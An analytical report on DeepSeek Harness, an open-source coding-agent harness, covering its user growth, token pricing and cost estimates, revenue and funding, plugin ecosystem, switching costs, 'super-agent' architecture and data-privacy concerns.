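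October is the more relevant period because most of DeepSeek's growth took place then. Voronoi's *Anthropic Claude Corporate Logins Up Another 14% in October* (2026) reports an estimate of corporate logins to Claude by the web analytics company Similarweb, based on visits to the page employees reach after signing in through their employer. These visits rose 14.1% in October and reached a daily record in mid-November. Visits to Anthropic's developer console rose 37% in October.

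This is fairly good evidence against a large loss of business customers. Employees usually sign in once a day even if they work in a desktop tool such as Claude Code, so many of them pass through the corporate login page. However, the estimate covers all of Claude, and a rise in office use could hide a fall in coding. Companies also change suppliers slowly. Independent programmers who pay for their own subscriptions would probably leave first, and they don't use that page.

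OpenAI announced its 35 million weekly users on September 29, the day DeepSeek released the desktop app, so the figure doesn't cover what happened afterwards. The market was already growing fast by then, with OpenAI's agents gaining about 15 million weekly users in under six weeks. DeepSeek Harness gained 1.27 million daily users in the following five weeks, which could be at most 8.9 million weekly users.

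In a fast-growing market, a new product can gain many users without taking them from rivals. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. DeepSeek's growth came after a release that made its program usable for people outside that field, many of whom had probably never used a coding agent.

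DeepSeek Harness's users may instead have come from chatbots. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work within OpenAI. OpenAI's staff aren't typical, but the same change could be happening among people who used DeepSeek's chatbot and now want it to edit their files. If so, DeepSeek would be moving its own users from one product to another.

There are also good reasons to expect some users to switch. In June 虎嗅 warned that unpredictable token costs could push Codex users towards open-source alternatives. DeepSeek Harness can read a Claude Code user's hooks and instruction files, which makes it easy to try. But it can also start Claude Code or Codex as a subagent, so a programmer can become a DeepSeek user while remaining a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI, and both companies would count that person.

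### Access in China

Where the new users live also matters, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially offers its services in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from there in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by businesses based in China, even if they operate elsewhere, so a Chinese company's Singapore office, for example, can't open its own account.

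These limits keep out many ordinary customers, but some people in China still use Claude Code and Codex. DeepSeek's job advertisement for a product manager in Beijing asked for hands-on experience with both, so the company evidently expected to find applicants who had it. Reporters at 机器之心 and APPSO also used Codex in their tests of DeepSeek Harness.

An officially available product is attractive to them because a foreign account that breaks the supplier's rules may stop working at any time. Some may already have been running DeepSeek's models inside Claude Code. If those users move to DeepSeek Harness, Claude Code loses users but Anthropic loses little or no revenue, because they were paying DeepSeek for the model.

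DeepSeek's announcement, as reported, doesn't break down users by country. If most of the 1.54 million are in China, few of them had official access to Claude Code or Codex, and DeepSeek is more likely to be competing with WorkBuddy and Qwen Office. If a large share are in the United States or Europe, where people can also choose Claude Code or Codex, the same number would be much more worrying for Anthropic and OpenAI.

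## What does it cost, and how does DeepSeek earn from free software?

DeepSeek Harness is free, but users usually have to pay the company that runs the model they use with it. Amplifying lists the entry price as "$0 + model usage", with no tokens included. With most of the input cached, a 50-step task costs about 5 to 11 cents on DeepSeek's current model and $3.43 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Because the harness also works with other APIs, DeepSeek earns token fees only when users choose its own.

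### The price lists

Providers charge separately for new input, cached input and output. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning.

The rates below are in dollars per million tokens. DeepSeek's come from DeepakNess' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*, Claude's from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and GPT's from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and an OpenAI help page.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
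|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |

Fable and Astra are top-end models. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding, and GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much as Astra.

According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the peak rate applies on weekday mornings from 9:00 until noon and on weekday afternoons from 14:00 until 18:00, Beijing time, which covers most of the working day there. A programmer working office hours in New York pays the off-peak rate all day. The weekly report in DeepSeek's example, scheduled for Fridays at 17:00 Beijing time, would run at the peak rate, and moving it to 18:00 would halve the price.

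Many users of Claude Code and Codex pay a monthly fee instead. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. Yotta Labs (2026), an AI infrastructure company, reports that ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans include Astra with a cap on messages, and that Plus subscribers can use it in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Subscribers still have a reason to save tokens. Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* points out that the resent context uses up a plan's limits just as it adds to an API bill.

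### What a 50-step task costs

The 50-step task used earlier to estimate DeepSeek's traffic has 2.95 million input tokens. Suppose the model also writes 1,000 tokens per step, or 50,000 in all. Without caching, the provider charges the full rate for all the input. With ideal caching, only 108,000 input tokens are new and the other 2,842,000 are cached. On Fable, the cached version comes to:

0.108 × $8 + 2.842 × $0.20 + 0.05 × $40 = $0.86 + $0.57 + $2.00 = $3.43

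| Model | No caching | Most input cached |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.47 | $0.055 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.95 | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $6.40 | $1.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $25.60 | $3.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $32.00 | $6.42 |

Caching makes every model much cheaper, but it also widens DeepSeek's price advantage. Astra costs 68 times as much as off-peak V4.1-Flash without caching and 117 times as much with it. OpenAI charges a tenth of the new-input rate for cached text, while DeepSeek charges a fiftieth.

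These totals are approximate because companies divide text into tokens differently, and one model may need 30 steps where another needs 70. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the new-input rate to store text in Astra's cache, and a September rate card from Anthropic lists the same markup for its 5.1 models. That would add about 27 cents on Astra and, if the markup still applies, 22 cents on Fable.

The harness also affects the bill, because it determines how much of each request matches the previous one. 钛媒体 measured a 99% cache hit rate for V4-Pro in DeepSeek Harness, compared with 98% in Claude Code the day before. At V4-Pro's off-peak rates, that one-point difference would cut the input cost of the 50-step task by about 18%, since it halves the amount of text billed at the full rate. But the prompts were different on the two days, so the harness may not have caused the difference.

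The gap is smaller for subscribers than the table suggests. A hypothetical $100-a-month plan would be cheaper than Anthropic's API for someone who runs at least 30 Fable tasks a month, if its limits allow that many. The same $100 would buy about 1,800 of these tasks on V4.1-Flash at off-peak rates.

### If the cheaper model needs more attempts

If independent attempts each cost *C* and succeed with probability *p*, a success costs *C*/*p* on average. V4.1-Flash passed about 52% of Liu and Han's hard programming tasks in Claude Code, so a success would cost about 11 cents off-peak. At the same price per attempt, a model that succeeded once in twenty attempts would cost $1.09 per success, less than a third of the cost of one Fable attempt.

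However, the attempts aren't independent. Reruns changed the outcome of only 13% of those tasks, so a model that fails once will usually fail again. Paying for twenty attempts at a problem that V4.1-Flash can't solve wastes a small amount of money.

A better plan is to try the cheap model once and send only the failures to the expensive one. If *D* is the price of the cheap attempt and *F* the price of the expensive one, the average cost is:

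*D* + (1 − *p*)*F* = $0.055 + 0.48 × $3.43 = $1.70

That is half the cost of sending everything to Fable. The cheap attempt saves money on average whenever *p* is greater than *D*/*F*, which is 1.6% here. DeepSeek Harness suits this arrangement because it can start Claude Code as a subagent.

The calculation assumes that a cheap check, such as a test suite, detects the failures. If a person has to check the work, the result can easily change. The difference between the two models is $3.38 per task, which pays for less than three and a half minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. If the programmer spends ten minutes discovering that a fix doesn't work, that costs $10, more than the cheaper model saved. DeepSeek's price advantage therefore matters most for work that software can check, and for jobs run in large numbers.

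### The August price rise

DeepSeek announced steep price rises on the day it released the harness. V4-Pro had started at $3.48 per million output tokens, with a 75% discount due to end on May 31. VibecodedThis (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4-Pro Discount Is Now the Official Price*, reported that DeepSeek had made the discounted price of $0.87 permanent, but that price lasted eleven more weeks.

In early August DeepSeek warned customers of a possibly substantial API price increase, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026). It announced the details on August 13, and the new prices took effect on August 16. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that V4-Pro's output price would rise to $3.96 at peak times and V4-Flash's from $0.28 to $1.32, with both at half price off-peak. 钛媒体 reports that users, already unhappy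 with V4-Pro's performance, also objected to prices rising as soon as the model came out.

The new peak price was 14% above V4-Pro's original list price and the off-peak price was 43% below it, so DeepSeek could say it had mostly ended a sale. News coverage focused on output prices, but the rise in the cached-input price affected agents most. For V4-Pro, that price rose twelvefold at peak times, from $0.003625 on an older DeepSeek price page to $0.044. With most input cached, the cost of the 50-step task rose from 10 cents to 47 cents at peak times and 23 cents off-peak.

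DeepSeek said it was changing prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". Rai noted that it was also raising money and preparing to go public, which would make higher revenue useful. Both explanations fit better than rising costs, because DeepSeek was already charging far more than it cost to answer requests. Its gross margin on API sales was 82.9% from January to July, before the increase.

DeepSeek cut prices again on September 10 with V4.1-Flash, which costs 57% less than V4-Flash for cached input, 32% less for new input and 9% less for output. DeepSeek (2026) credited a more efficient design whose cache needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk storage. Yotta Labs reports that DeepSeek had planned to answer all V4-Pro requests with V4.1-Flash but dropped the plan before it took effect.

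The effect on a customer's bill depends on which model they used in July. Someone who moved from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash now pays 5.5 or 11 cents for the sample task instead of 10, and gets a model with higher scores. Someone who moved from V4-Flash paid 3.7 cents in July and now pays one and a half to three times as much.

### Why give away a harness that runs rivals' models?

In its August 15 article, 钛媒体 suggested that DeepSeek is giving the harness away so that it can charge more for its models once enough people use it. The problem is that people using the harness can pay for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models instead.

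A second article in 钛媒体 (TMTPost), published on August 20, argues that DeepSeek would accept that because it is giving up control over users to gain wider distribution. A harness and a model are complements, like printers and ink, so making one cheaper increases demand for the other. If free software makes agents easier to build, people will build more of them, and those agents will make more calls to models. DeepSeek can then compete for these calls on quality and price. If an open harness tripled the number of calls, DeepSeek would need just over a third of them, at the same price, to earn more than it would from a locked harness that gave it every call.

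According to the article, a team can also change models while keeping the plugins, skills and workflows it has built. The team would then depend on DeepSeek Harness even if it stopped using DeepSeek's models. Agents also suit DeepSeek's new pricing because, unlike a chat, a batch of tests or a scheduled report can often wait for cheaper hours.

This argument is weakest on the size of the market. Codex CLI and OpenCode were already free and open source, so many of the new agents might have appeared without DeepSeek. In that case, DeepSeek has opened its product to rivals and gained little in return. The rise in users after the desktop release, however, is some evidence that it did reach new people. DeepSeek also earns nothing directly from a team's dependence on the harness, because the harness is free.

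Users can also use DeepSeek's model without its API, because other companies can host the published weights. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026), which tracks prices on OpenRouter, shows V4.1-Flash at $0.02 per million input tokens in mid-November and at $0.15, DeepSeek's own off-peak price, on November 26. A developer who followed these changes could sometimes have paid much less than DeepSeek charges.

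DeepSeek's low price for cached text gives it some protection against other hosts. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists the same prices for new input and output as DeepSeek charges at peak times, but its $0.13 price for cached input is about three times DeepSeek's. The sample task would cost 71 cents at Doubleword, compared with 47 cents at DeepSeek's peak prices and 23 cents off-peak. Agents mostly send text the model has seen before, so a host can match DeepSeek's prices for new input and output and still be a poor choice for them.

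The November usage figures allow a rough estimate of the harness's revenue. If the 92 trillion daily tokens had the same mix as the sample task, they would bring in $1.7 million a day at V4.1-Flash's off-peak rates and $3.4 million at peak rates. That is about $1 to $2 per user per day, or $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year. The actual figure is probably lower, because DeepSeek gave away tokens with the desktop app and spends a customer's free balance before the paid one. Some of these users were already paying DeepSeek through Claude Code or other software, so part of the revenue may not be new. Even a third of the lower estimate would be about $200 million a year.

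### Revenue, investors and chips

DeepSeek earns little for a company with so many users. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* puts its revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at 475 million yuan ($70.7 million). It made a net loss of about 715 million yuan over the same period, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). DeepSeek can have a high gross margin and still lose money because gross margin subtracts only the cost of serving customers, not spending such as training new models.

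DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by late September, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Annualized revenue scales a recent short period up to a year, so this figure implies about $83 million a month, more than DeepSeek had earned from January to July. The figure predates the desktop app, so the growth in harness users after the app's release can't explain it.

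张 reports in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors the price rise hadn't driven customers away. The revenue figures don't show whether he's right, because the increase, which 张 gives as 2.3 to 4.5 times, could double revenue without any growth in use. Customers may have stayed but sent fewer requests. Liang also had a reason to sound confident, since DeepSeek was asking those investors for money.

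DeepSeek took no outside money in its first three years, when Liang's investment fund financed it, but it raised about 51 billion yuan in June. 虎嗅 reports that a second round of about 100 billion yuan closed on October 22, at ten times the original target. 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) later put that round at 105.5 billion yuan, or roughly $16 billion, and the company's value at 615.5 billion yuan. Tencent, whose WorkBuddy competes with DeepSeek Harness for office users, contributed 10 billion yuan to each round. DeepSeek hopes to apply for a listing in Shanghai as early as the end of this year.

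With that much money, DeepSeek can afford to give software away for years. Liang told investors that increasing revenue wasn't a priority. Nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API, since the chatbot is free and has no advertising. But more than 70% of the company's computing capacity goes to training new models, 张 reports, which leaves less than 30% for chatbot users and API customers.

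Chips may therefore limit the harness more than money does. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a data centre with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. At the September price of over 250,000 yuan each, the chips alone would cost at least 40 billion yuan, or nearly 40% of the second funding round. Liang estimates that four Huawei chips match the performance of one Nvidia chip, so the order would equal about 40,000 Nvidia chips.

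DeepSeek can't yet buy all the Huawei chips it wants. 虎嗅 reports that Huawei could initially supply only about 16,000, a tenth of the order, and The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026) says the timetable depends on Huawei's production. Until more chips arrive, a surge in harness users would force DeepSeek to take capacity from training, raise prices again or let other companies serve some of the demand. The off-peak discount helps by moving work to hours when machines would otherwise be idle. Liang has told investors that DeepSeek's smaller models run well on gaming chips and can handle most everyday tasks, which could free the scarcer chips for training.

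## Is DeepSeek building an ecosystem, as experts told Global Times?

DeepSeek is clearly trying to build an ecosystem, and outside developers responded quickly. By November, DeepSeek counted about 35,000 third-party plugins and said about 60% of active users had built or installed at least one. But many of the plugins may not work, the official marketplace was still only planned as of November 9, and the software's open design makes it fairly easy to leave.

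### What the article says

The claim comes from Zhang's article in Global Times, published on November 9, 2026. Global Times is Chinese state media, so it has a reason to present Chinese technology favourably. Its usage figures for the harness come from DeepSeek.

Unnamed experts in the Global Times article expect DeepSeek's competition with OpenAI and Anthropic to shift from model prices to the breadth of their ecosystems once DeepSeek's planned marketplace and incentives for plugin authors exist, if it keeps its core users. This is more cautious than the headline, which credits an "expert" with the view that DeepSeek is "focusing on building out ecosystems, expanding user base". Nobody in the article says quite that. The article doesn't define "core users", and without retention figures nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether it is keeping them.

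Tian Feng, the only expert the article names, used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian talks mostly about China's AI industry as a whole. Tian thinks companies now compete more over ecosystems than over models, and that a good model also has to fit into people's workflows and create value there. Tian also sees "strong user stickiness", but the article's evidence is about how much people use AI, not how long they stay. Tian cautions that usage can't replace profitability or guarantee that every company succeeds. This caution applies to DeepSeek, which was still losing money in the summer.

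The article also quotes Bloomberg, which wrote that DeepSeek is "positioning itself as an open, developer-driven agent ecosystem". Bloomberg says DeepSeek wants to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on the breadth of applications built around its technology, as well as on performance and cost. This describes a strategy, which may not succeed. The unnamed experts' prediction is so similar to Bloomberg's account that it may not be independent.

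### What would count as an ecosystem?

None of these voices defines an ecosystem, and a long list of plugins isn't enough. An ecosystem that would worry Anthropic or OpenAI should meet four conditions:

- Outside developers build things for the product.
- Users install what they build.
- New users attract more developers, and new plugins attract more users.
- Leaving becomes costly.

Phone apps meet all four. People buy phones that have the apps they want, developers write for the phones people own, and someone who switches systems may have to buy some apps again.

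The third condition can be put in numbers. Suppose each new user leads to *a* more useful plugins on average, and each useful plugin attracts *b* more users. Each new user then brings in *r* = *ab* further users, who bring in others in turn. If *r* is below 1, a gain of *G* users eventually becomes:

*G* + *rG* + *r*²*G* + … = *G*/(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.2, for example, 1,000 new users become 1,250. If *r* is close to zero, the product's plugins do little for its growth.

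### How many of the plugins work?

Developers quickly began making plugins. 爱范儿's *网友把DeepSeek Harness玩成了赛博乐高，我们挑出了最有意思的11个插件* (2026) counted fewer than 300 during closed testing and more than 6,000 four days after the public release. The count covers GitHub projects labelled `dsh-plugin`, a label anyone can add to any project.

| Date | Plugins | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
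| Closed testing, before August 13 | Under 300 | n/a |
| August 17 | Over 6,000 | About 1,400 |
| August 25 | About 11,000 | About 600 |
| November 4 | About 35,000 | About 340 |

The first daily average assumes that the count was still near 300 at release. The last count comes from DeepSeek's announcement, which, as 凤凰网 reports it, doesn't explain what qualifies as a plugin. If DeepSeek used the same GitHub label, developers were adding plugins more slowly in the autumn than in the first two weeks. A slowdown is normal after a launch, and the ten-week average could hide a new rise in October, when the number of users grew most.

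The August counts included many projects that weren't plugins. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板* (2026) examined the 11,000 labelled projects and concluded that fewer than 1,000 were in use. A résumé generator from 2020, six years older than the harness, ranked fourth in GitHub's default ranking after its owner added the label.

雷峰网 also analysed records from someone who had checked the projects one by one and published the reasons for 1,883 rejections. In 93% of cases, the harness had no way to install the project. Most of these projects weren't empty; in a random sample of 50, only one was smaller than 5 kilobytes, and the median was 407 kilobytes. Some contained finished plugins whose developers had left out a required line or never published the package. Others were separate programs, such as Windows launchers for the harness. About 30% were written in languages that can't be used for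 plugins, because plugins have to install through npm.

If the share in use had stayed at roughly 9%, as in August, about 3,000 of the 35,000 plugins would have been in use in November. The real share could be higher or lower, because developers have had time since August to fix their packages or abandon them.

The total of 35,000 plugins is also less impressive because, in Creator mode, the agent writes plugins for the user. The timer in DeepSeek's demonstration took under five and a half minutes to build. At that speed, a hundred people using agents could produce 35,000 plugins in a little over 30 hours each. Serious plugins take much longer, but a large number of plugins no longer implies much human effort.

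Making plugins easier to create could even weaken the market for them, because someone who can get a timer by asking for it has no reason to look for one in a marketplace. A marketplace is more useful for plugins that need continuing work, such as a connection to an accounting service whose software keeps changing.

### What the 60% includes

DeepSeek's 60% figure doesn't separate people who built a plugin from people who installed one. The difference matters a lot for an ecosystem, because installing a stranger's plugin shows that the exchange between developers and users is working. A user who asks creator mode for a timer and never shares it has extended the program but hasn't given anyone else a reason to use it.

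The figure has stayed about the same as the audience has changed. On September 30, 智东西 reported that about 60% of users already had third-party plugins. Daily users then rose more than fivefold after the desktop release. If the share applies to daily users, the number with a plugin rose from about 163,000 to 924,000. Newcomers must have adopted plugins at about the same rate as the earlier users, many of whom were developers. But the September figure counted people who "used" third-party plugins, while the November one also covers anyone who had ever built or installed one. If DeepSeek changed the definition, the share still using them may have fallen.

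The desktop app probably helped, because it replaced typed installation commands with a page where users enter a package's name. But they still have to know the name, which in August created demand for ways to find plugins. The most downloaded plugin in 雷峰网's study was dsh-market, an unofficial marketplace that lets people search for, install and update other plugins from the harness's settings. It had about 159,000 downloads a week, 24% as many as the harness's main package. Anyone who installed dsh-market and no other plugin would presumably count towards the 60%.

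Most people want fairly ordinary things from plugins. 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026) lists a sidebar for files and code, a tool that tracks how much context is left, and others that control a browser or help a text-only model understand screenshots. Some plugins are just for fun, and 爱范儿 found a separate marketplace for skins, including one that makes the program look like Windows XP.

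Almost nobody uses the feature that sets DeepSeek Harness apart, the option to replace its agent loop. 雷峰网 searched 2,143 plugins in a community registry, and then GitHub, for replacements and found two. One hands the work to Kimi Code, another company's agent, and had 438 downloads a week. The other lets a user pause a turn and resume it after a restart. By contrast, 69 plugins were for connecting models. The most popular of these, with about 6,000 downloads a week each, let people use their Codex, Claude, Grok or Kimi subscriptions inside the harness.

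These plugins are useful to DeepSeek's users but bring DeepSeek no token fees. They support Bloomberg's description of an open ecosystem led by developers. They also show that the ecosystem can grow without building up what Bloomberg called "its AI technology", if that means DeepSeek's models.

### Do users and developers attract each other?

The jump in users after the desktop release suggests that easier installation matters more than the choice of plugins, but plugins could still have an effect. If roughly 3,000 plugins are in use, there are about two for every 1,000 daily users. If new users bring in new plugins at the same rate, each useful plugin would have to attract about 100 daily users for *r* to reach 0.2. A plugin that adds an important missing feature might attract that many, but a cosmetic one, such as a Windows XP skin, probably wouldn't.

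DeepSeek could settle much of this by publishing how long people with third-party plugins keep using the harness, compared with people without them. That comparison would need careful interpretation, since the most committed users are also the most likely to install plugins.

A more immediate problem is that plugins stop working. DeepSeek had warned of this in its launch post and, in capital letters, in the project's README, but by November developers were complaining. 快科技's *DeepSeek Harness插件系统被吐槽 负责人承诺升级* (2026) reports that after an upgrade, an outdated plugin could crash the harness or prevent it from starting.

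The risk grows with each plugin. If a plugin has a 95% chance of surviving an upgrade and a user has ten, the chance that all ten survive is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This assumes that they fail independently, but one changed interface may break several at once. Still, a user who depends on ten plugins has good reason to put off upgrading, and a developer with ten plugins has to check them all again.

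Tianyi Cui, who leads the Harness team, responded to the complaints on November 7, saying that upgrades and compatibility were improving and that an official marketplace was coming. 快科技 argues that only an official marketplace can solve the compatibility problem, which seems too strong. An official marketplace could test each plugin against each new version and hide the ones that fail, but so could an unofficial one, and developers would still have to rewrite their plugins. Stable interfaces would help more. DeepSeek has promised those too, but it would have to change its interfaces more slowly than it has so far.

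### The marketplace and the support programme

Along with its November figures, DeepSeek announced the official marketplace, where developers could publish plugins and users could find them, and a support programme for plugin authors. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) describes the programme as token incentives, technical exchanges and recommendations of the authors' work.

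Neither the marketplace nor the support programme was running on November 9, when Amplifying last checked its entry on the harness. Developers could fill in a form to express interest in the programme, but DeepSeek hadn't published any rules. The marketplace may have opened since, but there seem to be no reports that it has, and DeepSeek's product page directs people to the list of labelled projects on GitHub for community plugins.

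Until an official marketplace opens, the desktop app has an experimental "Discover" tab where users can add catalogues run by other people. This is more than DeepSeek offered in August, when 雷峰网 found no official catalogue, search function or list of compatible versions. At that time, DeepSeek advised plugin authors only to add the GitHub label.

Token grants would cost DeepSeek much less than they are worth to developers. At the gross margin it reported for January to July, serving $100 worth of tokens cost it about $17. Grants also give authors a reason to build and test with DeepSeek's models. But tokens don't cover living expenses, and an author who has stopped enjoying the work may not want more of them.

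In *DeepSeek Harness 发布后，Agent 这门生意变了*, an August commentary carried by 虎嗅, Zeztz (2026) argues that DeepSeek will gain influence only if other participants make money. Zeztz imagines a supply chain in which specialist companies sell single parts of an agent, such as a sandbox or an approval system. A law firm could buy these parts and focus on the legal work.

The commentary's most convincing example is a company whose IT department rejects an agent because its sandbox breaks internal rules. With DeepSeek Harness, the company could replace the sandbox with one in its own private cloud, connect its own login and audit systems, and keep the rest. NodeOps, whose plugin moves the agent's work to its own servers, already has a business reason to maintain this kind of replacement. Such companies can offer the plugin for free because customers pay for the service behind it. Independent developers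 without a service to sell are more likely to need DeepSeek's support.

Zeztz also warns that openness creates work, because more plugins mean more security reviews, compatibility tests and versions to manage. DeepSeek plans to take on part of this work, but 凤凰网 notes that a lasting developer community will also depend on the quality of the plugins and whether people need them.

### How do the rivals' markets compare?

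Anthropic ran a collection of 2,282 Claude Code plugins in August, according to 雷峰网. It is fairer to compare that number with the 2,143 plugins in the community registry for DeepSeek Harness at the time than with DeepSeek's 35,000. Outside developers had produced the DeepSeek Harness collection within two weeks, though the two collections may have different standards for inclusion.

In both collections, about 55% of the plugins gave the agent new abilities, such as tools, memory or speech, and about 40% were for entertainment or for managing other plugins. The skins and plugin shops are therefore normal for this kind of software and don't show that DeepSeek's developers are less serious than Anthropic's.

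Codex has no comparable figure, but it also has plugin marketplaces, so both rivals had official channels before DeepSeek did. Users of either product could look in one place and hold one company responsible for it, while DeepSeek's users had to choose among catalogues run by third parties.

DeepSeek can offer plugin authors more control in return, because its plugins can replace the agent loop and the session log, and Claude Code's can't. This will matter to the ecosystem only if someone uses it to build something people want and can't get elsewhere. That hadn't happened yet in August, when there were two loop replacements, one of which existed mainly to add a pause button.

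The experts' prediction also assumes that "breadth" can become the main thing companies compete on. All three companies can have thousands of plugins, and most users will install only a few. A missing connection to the one program a business uses every day would matter more to it than 10,000 extra plugins.

### How hard is it to leave?

People who switch from DeepSeek Harness to another harness can take much of what they added with them. Skills and MCP tools work in most major harnesses, and a programmer who brought hooks and instruction files from Claude Code can take the same files back.

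Cordis plugins, however, have to be rewritten to work in Claude Code or Codex. Qiniu, a Chinese cloud company, explains in a developer guide that a plugin exports a function called `apply(ctx)`, which connects it to the harness's shared context. Claude Code and Codex have no such context. The more a plugin relies on features specific to DeepSeek Harness, the harder it is to rewrite. A plugin that only searches a database could probably become an MCP tool with little effort, but one that adds a panel, changes the agent loop and stores its own settings has no direct equivalent.

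Agents are also lowering this barrier. If an agent can write a simple plugin in about five minutes, another can probably rewrite it for a different harness nearly as fast. It may be harder to discover all the small things a team's old setup did, especially if the person who built it has left.

The MIT licence also lets users leave DeepSeek without giving up the harness. Another company could copy the code, release its own version and run the existing plugins. Tencent, for example, could use the code in WorkBuddy without asking permission. A copy would need steady work to follow DeepSeek's interface changes and keep running new plugins, but the option of switching to one limits how badly DeepSeek can treat its users. Zeztz similarly argues that the harness would lose its appeal if DeepSeek hurried to charge for it or lock people in.

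An official marketplace could shift some power back to DeepSeek. Google has similar power over Android. Anyone may copy Android's open-source code, but a phone maker needs Google's agreement to include the Play Store, where most people get their apps. If DeepSeek's marketplace became the usual place to find plugins, DeepSeek would decide which ones appear first and which plugin authors get rewards. Copies of the harness wouldn't automatically have access to the marketplace. DeepSeek hasn't announced any such restriction, and developers could still distribute their packages through npm.

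DeepSeek also plans to train future models to work better in its harness, according to 智东西. If it succeeds, customers who change the model or the harness may get worse results, even though the licence lets them change either. So far there's little sign of this. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Flash did about equally well in Claude Code and in DeepSeek's harness.

DeepSeek Harness therefore does poorly on the fourth condition, partly on purpose. Its openness makes developers more willing to start using it, though it also makes leaving easy. That may be a sensible trade-off for a company that came late to the market, but it means DeepSeek has to rely on the tool's usefulness to keep users.

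### From plugins to "super-agents"

DeepSeek says it wants the harness to become the "operating system of the agent era", with DeepSeek supplying the general functions and other developers serving particular industries and tastes. The Harness team's October 31 article on super-agents describes more specifically what might run on that system.

The team's starting problem is that an agent normally belongs to a single session, so a person who wants five things done has to open several sessions, remember which one has what information, and keep checking on them. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* (2026) reports that the team wants the system to manage this, so that people can concentrate on making decisions and accepting or rejecting the results.

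*DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构* (李, 2026) lists four qualities a super-agent should have. It should be continuous, so that if a user chooses plan A in a chat and then switches to plan B in a GitHub comment, the agent follows the change. It should be efficient enough to accept a new instruction before finishing the last one. It should also be proactive, acting on events without waiting for an order, and persistent, staying online and recovering from faults.

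The design borrows from ordinary computer systems. Its two layers include a Router, which decides what to do with incoming messages, and Workers, which carry out the tasks. Events start the work, and the agent can communicate through several channels without waiting for a reply in each. Computation is kept separate from stored information, so a failed process shouldn't erase the agent's memory. An external "watchdog" program monitors the system and helps it recover.

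In the team's test, the super-agent finished half of its tasks within 12.4 minutes and 95% within 15.7 minutes. 李 reports that this was clearly better than a single session with subagents. The small gap suggests that few tasks got stuck behind others. But the team used artificial tasks in a simplified environment, and the design used more tokens.

In one part of the test, the team removed a shortcut that sends some messages straight to a Worker that has subscribed to them, without a decision by the Router. The Router then made about 30% more decisions, and the number of tokens read from the cache rose from 23.23 million to 31.77 million. The extra cached tokens would cost less than three cents at V4.1-Flash's off-peak price and $8.54 at GPT-6 Astra's price. An agent that runs all day and constantly rereads its context is therefore much cheaper to run on DeepSeek's models, which gives DeepSeek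 a commercial reason to develop this kind of agent.

DeepSeek already uses an agent internally. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* reports that it runs continuously and helps fix bugs, respond to code reviews and develop the harness. When a team member mentions a problem in a group chat, the agent can recognise a possible bug, try to reproduce it and look for a fix without being asked. DeepSeek hasn't published how often the agent is right or how often it interrupts people unnecessarily.

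The team open-sourced a prototype, but 李 describes it as closer to a way of thinking than a product. To sell something like it to ordinary users, DeepSeek would need a cloud service like its rivals', which the harness still lacked in November. Planned features include remote and mobile use, long-term memory and shared sessions.

A super-agent could also make leaving much harder than plugins do. After a year in a team's chats and code reviews, it would have a record of why the team made its decisions, who usually handles which problems and what the team had already tried. The team could copy that record to another harness, but the new agent might not make good use of it. If DeepSeek hosted the record on its own servers, the MIT licence on the harness wouldn't by itself give the team a way to move it.

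## What happens to users' files, and who checks the plugins?

A coding agent sends the text of the files it reads to whoever runs its model. In DeepSeek Harness, a plugin that is on by default also sends the session log to DeepSeek. Third-party plugins are a separate risk. In an August test, a plugin could read the user's files and keys at every permission level. By early November, DeepSeek had announced no rules for reviewing plugins.

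### What leaves the computer

In the label repair, once the agent has read `src/label.ts`, the harness sends the file's contents to the company running the model, and sends them again with every later request until it shortens the context. If the agent prints a settings file containing a password, the company receives the password too.

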